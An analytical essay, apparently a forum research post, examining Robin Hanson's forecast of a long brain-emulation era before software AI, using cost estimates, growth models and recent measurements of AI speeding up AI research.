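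Hanson's question works badly for brain mapping because the answer depends on how progress is measured. Researchers mapped 300 neurons in 1986 and 140,000 in 2024, and a human brain has 86 billion. Counted in neurons, they have covered less than two millionths of the distance, and at that pace they need more than 20 million years. Counted in multiplications by ten, they have covered almost a third, and at a constant pace they would finish in about 2107. Neither projection comes from a neuroscientist. The second measure makes more sense for a technology that improves by multiples, but Hanson's question doesn't specify which to use. The AI researchers who answered 5 percent could also have used either measure.

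Mapping is also the easier half of the problem, because machines can work through chemically fixed tissue for years. Neural activity has to be recorded in a living brain, and light can't reach most of a mammal's neurons. Nobody has yet recorded 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recordings of mammals at the level of single neurons to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future, so modellers will have to infer how a human neuron behaves from its shape, connections and chemistry, which they don't yet know how to do. Zanichelli's team suggests learning the rules in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can check the answer. The team estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

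### What a human em would take

A writer who goes by djbinder estimated the costs in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Djbinder wrote the post with the language model Claude, which drafted most of the appendices, including some of the cost calculations, so the figures are reliable only as orders of magnitude.

Scanning one human brain with today's electron microscopes would take about 190,000 machine-years and cost on the order of $100 billion. A newer method swells the tissue with a gel until the connections are visible under ordinary light microscopes. If engineers combined its best chemistry with the fastest existing optics, the scan might take 16,000 machine-years and cost about $4 billion. djbinder compares the labour involved to that of a single large factory.

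Modelling how connections between neurons change is harder. Most existing models fix the strength of every connection, and djbinder thinks such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. It could not learn or form new memories. That is enough for some scientific purposes but not for Hanson's scenario, because his ems learn a trade before their employer copies them. To find out how connections change over hours and days, researchers would have to observe the same ones repeatedly in an intact brain, but the imaging methods that are detailed enough destroy the tissue. An em with slightly wrong rules for learning might resemble a person after years on some drug, recognisable but with altered emotions and habits.

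Djbinder estimates that running one em at human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. To compete with a worker paid $50 an hour, the price would have to fall 400- to 1,600-fold. If it halved every two years, an illustrative pace, that would take 17 to 21 years. Hanson's era begins when ems are cheap, which could be long after the first em, and software AI could overtake ems in the meantime. Djbinder also estimates a top speed of only about five times human speed, while Hanson's typical em runs at a thousand times human speed.

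Schons, quoted by djbinder, suggests that a convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and the first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. That is about when experts forecast AGI, but Schons calls his dates optimistic, makes them conditional on success with smaller brains, and adds that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. Djbinder thinks Schons means a generic brain with fixed connections, which would fall short of emulating a particular person who can hold a job. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the first technical roadmap for emulation in 2008, has given a median estimate of 2064 for the technology, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*.

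Djbinder expects AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, and concludes that emulation is unlikely to affect the transition to it. If anything, software AI would build the ems. Even then, Djbinder estimates that the work would take six months if everything succeeded the first time, and more realistically over a year. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, a mouse emulation would have to come before a human one, and the tissue needs weeks of chemical treatment.

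A broader group of experts also expects software AI to come first. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters in early 2025 about digital minds, defined as computer systems with subjective experience. Of these, 89 percent thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. The definition covers conscious AI of every kind as well as conscious brain emulations, so if an emulation would be conscious, it is at least as unlikely to arrive before AGI as digital minds in general. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected machine learning to produce the first digital mind.

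Caviola and Saad warn that the 89 percent may partly reflect confidence that AGI is near and greater uncertainty about when digital minds will arrive. They also recruited people who already took digital minds seriously, few of whom build brain models for a living. Alexander's 2016 complaint is therefore still partly justified, because nobody has asked a large sample of neuroscientists when emulation will work. But it no longer helps Hanson's critics much, since the specialists who have offered dates give little reason to expect a cheap, working em before the second half of the century.

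### How emulations could still come first

Emulations could arrive first if there were a lasting halt to AI development. Djbinder sees this as the main case in which early spending on emulation could be worthwhile, and thinks it improbable. Governments would have to maintain the halt for at least two decades on Schons's optimistic date, and for four to seven decades if his error bars are right. They would also have to exempt the tools that emulation needs. Researchers use AI software to trace neurons, and a single emulation would need a computing cluster large enough to train a powerful AI system, so a ban that limited such clusters might well stop emulation too.

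If the ban did hold, ems would arrive after people had already done much of the work on software AI and then stopped. Hanson's assumption that the field would be less than halfway to its goal would then be wrong. A long em era would depend on the ban lasting, since the difficulty of the remaining research might do very little to prolong it.

Software AI could also stall without any ban. Perhaps training works well where success is easy to check but never produces a system that can run a warehouse for a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a 20 percent chance that AGI, even in a sense that excludes physical work, does not arrive before 2100. This case suits Hanson best. If thousands of well-funded researchers had failed for half a century, that would be good evidence that human-level software AI is very hard to build, and the first ems would have reason to expect a long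 wait too. But software would already have taken many of the jobs Hanson gives them.

The last possibility is that emulation arrives sooner than anyone expects. Prices in this field sometimes collapse. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that proofreading a map of the mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and Schons now thinks the whole map could take five years and $100 million. Tracing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, tracing a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, so the price would have to fall nearly a thousandfold further to bring the total down to $10 billion.

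Besides a cheap map of the brain, the surprise would have to include a way to read a neuron's behaviour and learning rules from dead tissue. If AI systems discovered this, they would probably be close to human level already, and ems would have little time before human-level software AI arrived. If a few hundred neuroscientists discovered it next year, human-level software AI might still be decades away, or it might arrive soon after.

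## How much growth would come between emulations and software AI?

Suppose that emulations do arrive first. Hanson estimates how long they would then have by counting the progress AI still needs in doublings of the economy instead of years. His argument has five steps:

1. At its past pace, software AI would take about three centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield.
2. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so it would double 20 times in those three centuries.
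3. AI advances in step with innovation in general. If the economy speeds up, AI speeds up with it and still needs 20 doublings.
4. Emulations arrive when AI has come halfway, which leaves ten doublings.
5. The em economy doubles every month, so ten doublings take ten months.

Typical ems would run fast enough to experience a century or more during each doubling of the economy, so they would experience at least ten centuries over ten doublings. On this reasoning, the calendar length of a doubling hardly matters to ems. If the economy doubled once a year, an em running at 100 times human speed would still experience a century per doubling. But the hardware has to allow such speeds, and djbinder estimated a limit of five times human speed. At that speed, an em would experience ten monthly doublings as about four years.

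The argument holds even if most of these numbers change considerably. Hanson's full range for AI was two to four centuries, which leaves seven to 13 doublings after the halfway point. If the economy doubles every 19 years, as it did most recently, the estimate falls from ten doublings to eight. The third step matters much more, because it uses the past pace of AI research to forecast progress in an economy growing 180 times faster.

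### The calculation as a formula

Hanson doesn't write his argument as a formula, but it fits into a short one:

Doublings before software AI = *L* / (*s* × *a*)

*L* is the innovation that AI still needs when ems take over, measured in today's economic doublings. One unit is the progress AI would make in 15 years at its old pace, so *L* is 2 if AI would have needed another 30 years without ems. *s* is the share of growth that comes from innovation, relative to today's share. If em growth relied on innovation half as much as present growth does, *s* would be 0.5 and each doubling would bring half as much innovation. *a* is the speed of AI progress relative to other innovation, with today's ratio set at 1.

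The table assumes monthly doubling and ems at 1,000 times human speed.

| Case | *L* | *s* | *a* | Doublings | Objective time | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's starting point | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 months | 830 years |
| AI progress twice as fast, relative to other innovation | 10 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 months | 420 years |
| Innovation half as important to growth | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 20 months | 1,700 years |
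| Both of these changes | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 10 months | 830 years |
| AI closer to human level when ems arrive | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 170 years |
| The same, with AI progress ten times as fast | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 6 days | 17 years |
| AI progress a hundred times as fast | 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 3 days | 8 years |

The first four rows cover the cases Hanson takes seriously. He doubts that ems could even double AI's relative speed, and points out that five doublings would remain if they did. He also expects innovation to matter less to em growth and hardware to improve more slowly, which would lengthen the era by about as much.

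Changing *s* is unlikely to support the case for a very short era. It would have to rise well above 1, but an economy that can manufacture its workers should depend less on new ideas. People who expect such an era need a small *L* or a large *a* instead. Fitting ten innovation doublings into three hours would require AI progress to become about 2,400 times faster relative to everything else. If *L* were only 0.1, or about 18 months of work at the old pace, a 24-fold increase would be enough.

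The effects of moderate doubts about both numbers also multiply. If AI was 30 years from completion when ems arrived, and ems then made its relative progress ten times faster, Hanson's ten months would shrink to six days, though neither assumption sounds extreme beside the claim that AI would follow within hours.

*L* would depend on how ems came to be first. Ten might be too low if AI research had stalled for a long time, while a ban imposed when AI was just short of human level could leave *L* close to zero. Hanson's halfway point doesn't fit either history very well.

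### Growth from ideas and growth from copies

Hanson expects em growth to come more from making copies and less from new ideas, because factories can duplicate workers along with machines. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) draws a similar distinction between automating production and automating research. Growth rises to a much higher rate when machines can make more machines, but the rate itself keeps rising if machines can also improve themselves through research. Copying alone could therefore make the em economy rich and fast-growing without bringing software AI any closer.

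Hanson uses copying to argue for a longer era. If half of em growth came from making more ems, ten innovation doublings would take twenty economic ones. But extra copying doesn't delay software AI in calendar time. Suppose ideas arrive at a fixed pace, and copying lets the economy double in one month instead of two. Then *s* halves and the number of economic doublings before software AI doubles, but software AI arrives on the same day, in a much bigger em economy.

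The date depends on the pace of innovation, and Hanson's argument works only if that pace rises greatly. With monthly doubling and an *s* of 0.5, it would have to be 90 times faster than now. Whether that is plausible depends on what drives innovation.

In the main model of Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), general technology improves by 1 percent a year, however fast the economy grows. Once machines can do every human job, the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Technology then improves by only 1.5 percent per doubling, compared with about 17 percent today, so *s* falls to roughly 0.1. If AI also advanced at a fixed yearly rate, ten innovation doublings would still take 160 years, and the economy would double more than a hundred times in that period.

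In a variation, technology improves with experience, measured by everything the economy has ever produced. Each doubling of that total improves technology by 17 percent, whether the doubling takes 16 years or a month, so *s* stays at 1. Hanson's ten-month estimate depends on a similar assumption.

The main model, which Hanson chose to be conservative, is too slow for ems, since researchers who think a thousand times faster than people wouldn't improve technology at a human pace. The variation is too fast. With Hanson's values, growth accelerates without limit once machines take over 4 percent of human labour's share of output, and computers have arguably taken over that much already without causing such growth. An *s* of 0.5 is a reasonable compromise, but Hanson offers it as an illustration and doesn't derive it from either version.

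### Does AI keep pace with everything else?

Hanson supports the third step by arguing that the economy now grows mainly through innovation. For the economy to double, people must on average double what they can do across all its sectors, so AI should advance by its usual amount during each doubling. He doesn't expect a larger economy to innovate faster, even though it has more to spend on research, because growth has stayed fairly steady as the economy has expanded. Presumably, researchers make the easy discoveries first.

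The step requires the ratio between AI progress and other progress to stay constant, but fields can advance at different rates. In Hanson's 2001 model, computer prices halve every two years, so they halve eight times while the economy doubles once.

Recent history doesn't fit that assumption well. According to Epoch AI's index, AI progress sped up in 2024, while the world economy showed no comparable acceleration. Points on that index aren't units of economic output, so we can't calculate *a* from them. But the ratio clearly isn't fixed. When companies move money and skilled people into one field, it can progress faster than others.

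Hanson could reply that earlier AI booms faded, and that fast and slow periods average out over ten doublings. But one fast period could be enough to reach software AI before a slow one offsets it. If *L* is ten and AI advanced at ten times its usual relative pace for a single doubling, it would make all the required progress in that doubling.

He also argues that *a* could fall below 1. Better computer hardware has driven some of AI's past progress, and he expects hardware to improve more slowly in future relative to other technologies. This is plausible for the decades before ems, but much less so afterwards. Ems run on computers, and they have to be cheap before they can take over most work. An economy that could afford billions of them should have enough hardware for software AI, unless software AI needed far more computing than a whole emulated brain.

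Slow hardware would also weaken his case for rapid growth. By the equations of his 2001 model, falling computer prices account for about 41 of the 45 percentage points of yearly growth once machines do the work. If prices stopped falling, growth would drop to about 4 percent, which is today's rate in the model. Ems would also have unusually good reasons to keep improving computers, since they run on them. So it seems wrong to expect slow hardware to cancel much of whatever ems add to AI research.

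### Could an economy double every month?

Economists find the last of the five steps the hardest to believe. Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" in his 2016 review for Econlib.

Hanson gets the figure partly from past growth eras and partly from manufacturing. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own components in three days of constant use. If the other half took as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about a week, and if it took ten times longer, in about five weeks. Hanson combines this with estimates of how quickly factories could produce their own mass, and concludes that present manufacturing could copy itself in a few weeks to a few months. He picks one month as a concrete figure for the rest of the book.

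The printer is weak evidence of how fast a whole economy could grow. The missing half includes the parts that are hardest to make, and the factor of ten is a guess. Someone also has to supply the plastic, the electricity and a building to put the printer in. Caplan thinks hundreds of such bottlenecks would slow growth. Zoning rules alone could hold up construction, natural resources and good locations would run short, and if ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. In a separate post on Econlib, he predicts that the world economy will never double in a single year, whatever happens with AI.

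In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that people could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. Cities and nations would have a strong incentive to remove obstacles to em growth, because one that did might quickly dominate the world. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson adds that Caplan seems to accept that standard growth models allow far faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers.

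This is a good answer to "never". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made the same point in the comments under Caplan's shorter post, asking which bottleneck no amount of technology could double in a year. But the reply gives no reason to expect doubling in a month rather than a year. Hanson also says regulation and other obstacles would delay the start of the em economy, and his book is mainly about what follows. Ems could take over most jobs while planning permission still took months, and software AI would keep advancing during that slow period.

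Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of LessWrong posts, tests the idea on the whole American economy. It uses government tables of what each of 398 industries must buy from the others to produce a dollar of output. It assumes that robots and AI do all the work, that technology otherwise stays the same, and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. It then calculates which mix of industries would reproduce itself fastest. In that mix, construction and machinery would make up more than a third of output, compared with about 6 percent now.

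If plants run around the clock, such an economy doubles in nine months to 1.2 years, allowing for poorer ores, costlier energy and construction delays. If people consume part of the output, doubling takes 1.2 to 2.2 years. The supply of workers doesn't limit this growth, since a humanoid robot that costs $30,000 to make would pay for itself in about six weeks, and a server able to replace office workers might do so in one. So Hanson is right that factories could turn out workers very quickly, but those workers would still need mines, power stations and buildings.

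Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows for changes in the economy's methods. Offices and other facilities that exist only for human workers are dropped, and cheap machines that wear out sooner replace durable ones, which Hanson also expects of ems. With these changes, the economy doubles in four to eight months.

Delays make it hard for the economy to grow much faster. Suppose new equipment starts producing three months after the economy commits the materials for it. If the economy doubles every month, it doubles three times during the wait, so its capital must be eight times as productive as it would need to be without the delay. Part 1 puts the average delay for buildings at two to three months, even with robot crews working day and night.

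Energy could also limit growth. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. According to Part 1, building the capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. That is only two doublings, so an era of ten or twenty doublings would need an energy source other than oil.

One engineer, commenting on Part 3, roughly estimated that making everything five times smaller would cut the doubling time to about five weeks. Most industrial processes speed up as they shrink, though ovens and electric motors don't. Tiny factories could later build full-sized ones. They might also suit ems, since Hanson expects the natural body for an em running at 1,000 times human speed to be about a millimetre tall. However, nobody has built an economy of such factories.

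These calculations leave out new technology, so they can't rule out monthly doubling, but a doubling time of one year is a better-supported starting point. The table shows how long ten doublings would take at each proposed rate.

| Estimate | Economy doubles every | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's book | 1 month | 10 months |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, changed methods | 4 to 8 months | 3.3 to 6.7 years |
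| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, present methods, everything reinvested | 9 months to 1.2 years | 7.5 to 12 years |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, present methods, some consumption | 1.2 to 2.2 years | 12 to 22 years |
| Hanson's 2001 model | 18 months | 15 years |
| Twice today's growth rate, which would amaze Caplan | 7.5 years | 75 years |

Caplan's doubts therefore imply a longer em era in calendar time, so they don't support the view that it would last hours. If he is right about growth and Hanson is right about everything else, humans would live alongside ems for most of a lifetime before software AI caught up. The last column assumes that each doubling of the economy brings as much innovation as it does today, but an economy that grew only by copying could double ten times without advancing AI.

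Even if the economy grew slowly, though, a large *a* would make the era short. If the economy doubled once a year and AI progress ran a hundred times faster than other innovation, the same ten innovation doublings would take about five weeks.

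## How much would emulated researchers speed up AI research?

An em society could choose its best AI researchers, make as many copies of them as it could afford, and run the copies fast. Most people who expect a short em era expect it for this reason. If this worked as well as they hope, software AI would arrive before the em economy had doubled once.

### From four years to a tenth of a second

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes an argument about speed that he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that human-level AIs start designing them. After two years the designers run twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. These periods add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite if physics allowed it.

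The argument includes only the time designers spend thinking. If building and testing machinery took one of the original two years, and faster thinking could not shorten that year, ten doublings would take about 12 years instead of four.

Chalmers doubts that emulation alone leads beyond human intelligence, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. Going further would require another method, but he suggests that ems running on fast hardware, or in large clusters, might find it much sooner than humans could.

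On Overcoming Bias, Hanson takes on a version with numbers, which he attributes to nobody in particular. Once ems are cheap, someone could run a million top researchers, each worth 100 average ones, at a million times human speed. Only about a thousand average researchers have worked on AI at any one time, so research effort would rise to

1,000,000 × 100 × 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100 billion

times its old level. Three centuries of progress would take a tenth of a second. And whoever built software AI first would gain so much that somebody would be sure to pay for the attempt.

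### Hanson's replies

Hanson first argues that, at a million times human speed, the team would cost at least as much as a trillion human-speed ems, not counting any extra paid for quality. The em economy would have to grow enormously before it could spare that much for one project.

How much the em economy would have to grow depends on its initial size. Suppose the era opens with ten billion human-speed ems, somewhat more than the number of people alive today. If a tenth of all em labour went into AI research, the economy would have to double ten times to supply the trillion researchers, which is as many doublings as in Hanson's entire em era. If only a hundredth did, it would have to double 13 times.

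So the tenth of a second is ruled out, at least early on. But the reply is much weaker against a smaller team. A million ems at the typical speed of 1,000 cost as much as a billion at human speed, a tenth of that opening population. At $50 an hour for each human-speed em, the team would cost $1.2 trillion a day, which nobody could pay for long. If the price fell a hundredfold, as it might in a world where wages barely cover the hardware, the team would cost $12 billion a day, which a rich government could pay for months.

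Hanson next replies that companies in other fields, such as batteries or accounting, could also copy their best researchers and speed them up. Only fields that depend heavily on slow physical processes would fall behind, and those that depend on them moderately could compensate by spending more money. AI would then gain only a modest lead over innovation in general.

This is a good argument, but we can roughly limit the size of the effect. If half of all innovation came from fields that could not speed up at all, and the other half kept pace with AI, AI would advance twice as fast as innovation as a whole. If 90 percent came from such fields, AI would advance ten times as fast. For it to advance a hundred times as fast for this reason, 99 percent would have to come from such fields, which is hard to believe even of an economy with a lot of mining and construction.

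However, the reply assumes that ems spread their effort evenly, while people who expect a race to software AI think ems would concentrate on AI. The reply also supports estimates of how many times the economy will double before software AI arrives better than it supports estimates of the date. If every field sped up together, AI would gain no lead over the others, but it would still arrive sooner.

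Hanson also questions the factor of 100 for quality. Some researchers publish many times as many papers as others, but we learn who they are only afterwards. If young copies of a star researcher were assigned to different problems, most would probably do less well than the original, because part of the star's success came from luck and from choosing the right topic. People differ by very large factors in pure mathematics, but he thinks the field contributes little to innovation overall.

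An em company can avoid some of this by waiting until a researcher has proved herself and then copying her with everything she has learned, though the copies won't share any luck that contributed to her success. In any case, the factor matters less than it seems to, because leaving it out only changes the tenth of a second to ten seconds.

The last reply is about how much research can achieve. Hanson argues that doubling the number of researchers about doubles the number of papers but increases useful progress by much less. Where people have measured the relationship, he says, progress seems to grow more like the square root of the number of researchers. And most innovation comes from people improving things as they make and use them, and from ideas that one field borrows from another, rather than from formal research.

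### What the square root allows

Hanson does not apply his square-root rule to the claim he is attacking. The square root of 100 billion is about 316,000, so research would go about 316,000 times faster, and three centuries of progress would take about eight hours.

That is a long way from a tenth of a second. But it is almost exactly the few hours that Hanson's critics expected.

A more modest team of a million researchers of average quality, running at 1,000 times human speed, would multiply Hanson's baseline effort by a million. Taking the square root gives a thousandfold speed-up. At Hanson's halfway point, about 150 years of work would be left at the old pace. The team would finish it in about eight weeks, before the em economy had doubled twice.

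The researchers would experience those eight weeks as 150 years, so in each year they experienced, they would advance AI as far as humans used to in a year. The era would be short for humans, but ems would experience it as fairly long, though well short of the 1,000 years that Hanson predicts for them.

The result is sensitive to the baseline. If the old rate of progress had taken the work of 100,000 people, counting engineers and all other contributors, the same team would speed research up only a hundredfold, and the 150 years would take 18 months. But the square root alone doesn't justify expecting a long em era, because even the square root of a million is a thousand.

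Cost can delay such a team, but not for ten doublings. So Hanson must rely mainly on his claims that other fields would speed up as well, and that much of what AI needs comes from outside AI research. The second claim could be decisive. If AI cannot reach human level without better chips, more data and practical experience, and these improve only as fast as the whole em economy, the wait is Hanson's ten months, however quickly the researchers finish their part. If clever algorithms can make up for missing chips and data, the wait is shorter.

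Some evidence supports his view. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of what has driven AI progress. The computing power used to train a model has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year. Multiplying the two gains gives the growth in what a training run can achieve, and computing power accounts for somewhat more than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The increase in computing power came mostly from chipmakers and investors rather than AI researchers.

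### Studies of research outside AI

In the book, Hanson supports his claim about diminishing returns with a 2011 study by Alston and others. Alexander found that the study relates crop productivity to government spending on agricultural research. It doesn't cover other fields or private research, which Alexander thinks usually has a much larger effect than public research. He thought one sentence about crops was very weak support for such a surprising claim about AI.

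He is right about the citation. Research on crops has to wait for crops to grow, and we can't learn from a study of funding what happens when researchers get faster. But Hanson has another argument that doesn't depend on crop research. Formal researchers are a tiny fraction of the workforce. If progress rose in proportion to their number, every country would be spending far too little on them, and countries that spent more should grow much faster. Hanson says there isn't much of a relation between research spending and growth, though he admits that studies vary.

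Countries use one another's discoveries, which weakens that argument. A country that does no research can still import new drugs and chips. So growth could depend heavily on the world's research even if it depends very little on any one country's.

The best-known evidence addresses a slightly different question, how research gets harder as a field advances. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed many more researchers over time just to keep progress steady. The philosopher David Thorstad gives this as one of his main reasons for doubting that AI will ever take off, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper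 on the subject.

The square-root rule describes what happens when more people work on the same problems at the same time. It doesn't account for the problems getting harder. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. If effort had to grow at the same rate for AI to keep up its old pace, it would rise about 20,000-fold over 150 years. By the end, a team of ems with a million times the original effort would have only about 50 times the effort humans would have been supplying by then. The square root of 50 is about 7, so the ems would start out a thousand times faster than humans and finish only seven times faster. If the team stayed the same size, it would take about four years to make those 150 years of progress, instead of eight weeks.

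In practice, the research team would grow with the economy. The table shows how long the remaining 150 years of work would take if the era began with ten billion human-speed ems, and both the economy and the team doubled every month. It uses the square-root rule and Hanson's baseline of a thousand researchers, but the calculation is not his.

| Share of em labour in AI research | If the problems stay equally hard | If they get harder |
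|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 19 months | 28 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 1 in 100 | 3 months | 12 months |
| 1 in 10 | 6 weeks | 8 months |

If the problems in AI research stay equally hard, a determined enough society can make the era very short. If they get harder at the assumed rate, even devoting a tenth of all em labour to them leaves the date close to Hanson's ten months. Hanson mentions this increasing difficulty only in passing, but it supports his estimate more than the square root does.

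The growth in the number of American researchers covers every field, so it may be a poor guide to how steeply AI problems get harder. If AI were already close to human level when ems arrived, there would also be little time for the problems to get harder.

### Waiting for the computer

In the calculations so far, a researcher who thinks twice as fast counts as two researchers. Hanson makes the same assumption, since he writes that doubling researchers' speed would not come close to doubling useful innovation. But studies of research have compared different numbers of people, and nobody has measured what happens when the same people think faster.

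Adding more emulated researchers should affect research differently from running them faster. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful pieces and put the results back together. Two teams that do the same work make only one discovery. Copies make this harder because they share blind spots. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than "an Einstein and ...". Ems have the same problem if most of them descend from about a thousand people.

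Making researchers faster, unlike adding more of them, doesn't require more coordination. If progress rose in proportion to their speed but only with the square root of their number, a million researchers at 1,000 times human speed would advance AI about 32,000 times faster than before. They would cover the 150 years in less than two days.

Emulated researchers (ems) couldn't speed up AI research if they had to run experiments. AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for computers, and a computer doesn't run faster because the researcher thinks faster. A training run that takes ten weeks would last about 190 years for an em at 1,000 times human speed. Chan and colleagues say that the largest runs can now take three months or more, which would be at least 250 years for the same em. Someone could pause the ems until the results came in, but a ten-week run would still take ten weeks.

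This changes the eight-week calculation, because eight weeks is too short for even one such run. Four runs would fit into Hanson's ten months, one after another. If building human-level software AI took twenty rounds of training a large model and studying what went wrong, it would take nearly four years, even if the ems thought instantly.

More hardware helps only up to a point. Trammell notes that it allows more experiments at once, but each experiment has steps that must wait for earlier ones, and only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten that sequence. He gives the example of a robot factory, which won't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers join the staff.

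Ems could reduce the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, finding methods that need less training, or using small, quick experiments to predict what would happen at full size. Researchers already do all of these, and Chan and colleagues find it unclear how far such methods can go. An em with a subjective century to analyse each result would presumably waste fewer runs. Hardware that can run an emulation a thousand times faster than a biological brain might also run training faster. But if djbinder is right that ems could manage only five times human speed, a ten-week run would feel like a year, and the wait would be much closer to what human researchers face now.

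Ems are programs, so they would also compete with experiments for computers. AI research depends heavily on experiments. According to an estimate in Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and about 10 percent for the final training of its products.

Their paper also offers a way to estimate what extra researchers would add. If a company spends its money sensibly, the share of spending that goes to an input roughly equals how strongly research responds to that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay has made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If that is right, 1 percent more research labour, with the same computers, would add about a third of 1 percent to overall research effort.

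Extrapolating this to a millionfold increase is a big leap, but it implies that research effort would rise only a hundredfold if computing for experiments stayed the same. Even with no further diminishing returns, 150 years of progress would then take 18 months. If Hanson's square root applied to that effort too, the same progress would take 15 years. This may count the same problem twice, since some of the diminishing returns he has in mind may come from researchers sharing equipment.

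But a society that can run ten billion ems must own far more computing hardware than exists today. With 1,000 times as much computing for experiments, effort would rise 10,000-fold, and the 15 years would shrink to 18 months. So a hardware shortage would matter most in the first months, when ems are still expensive. The ten-week training run could remain a problem even when chips are plentiful.

How useful an algorithm is also depends on hardware. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that most past improvements in algorithms mainly helped very large models. If future ones do too, a brilliant idea may be of little use until somebody builds the computers for it. Or perhaps researchers looked for such ideas because they expected bigger computers, and would have found ideas suited to smaller ones if hardware had been scarce. Nobody knows which is right, and the answer matters a good deal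 for ems, who would have a lot of time to think but comparatively few chips.

### AI that already helps to build AI

AI companies have recently begun a partial test of this by adding huge numbers of cheap digital workers to their own research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. These assistants are not ems, and people still direct most of the work, but the companies are finding out what happens when research labour suddenly becomes plentiful while computers, data and the length of a training run change less.

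Cunningham and colleagues ask whether each improvement in AI could speed up the next. They measure AI ability with Epoch AI's index. In the past, research effort and the efficiency of algorithms both grew about threefold a year, so they assume that doubling the effort eventually doubles the efficiency. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. For progress to keep accelerating with no other help, those 6.5 points must multiply research effort by at least 2.7, a gain of about 15 percent per point.

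Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose 16 points. Anthropic staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham's team thinks this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain works out to only 9 percent per point. So the loop was too weak to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team call the estimate "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

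Chan's team is more inclined to expect one. It relies on estimates from three areas of AI research in which efficiency has grown 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast as effort. If AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it down, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

Direct measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research have changed quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By September, it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its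 own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and none to faster growth in training computing.

That makes any claim that AI has not sped up AI research much out of date. METR also has a figure that is more informative about ems. Employees who used the company's best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive. If researchers really were 12 times as productive and progress only 1.9 times as fast, returns would follow roughly a fourth root. That is even lower than Hanson's square root, which would make progress 3.5 times as fast. With a fourth root, a millionfold increase in effort would speed research up about 35-fold, and 150 years of progress would take more than four years.

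This comparison is weak evidence. People are bad at judging their own productivity. The model was also new, so most of the progress that METR measured came before anyone could use it, and its effect may show up later. But if people spend much of their time waiting for experiments, we would expect a large gap between how fast they feel they are working and how fast the whole project moves.

METR nevertheless saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees that AI is speeding up the research but says "it's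 hard to say exactly how much".

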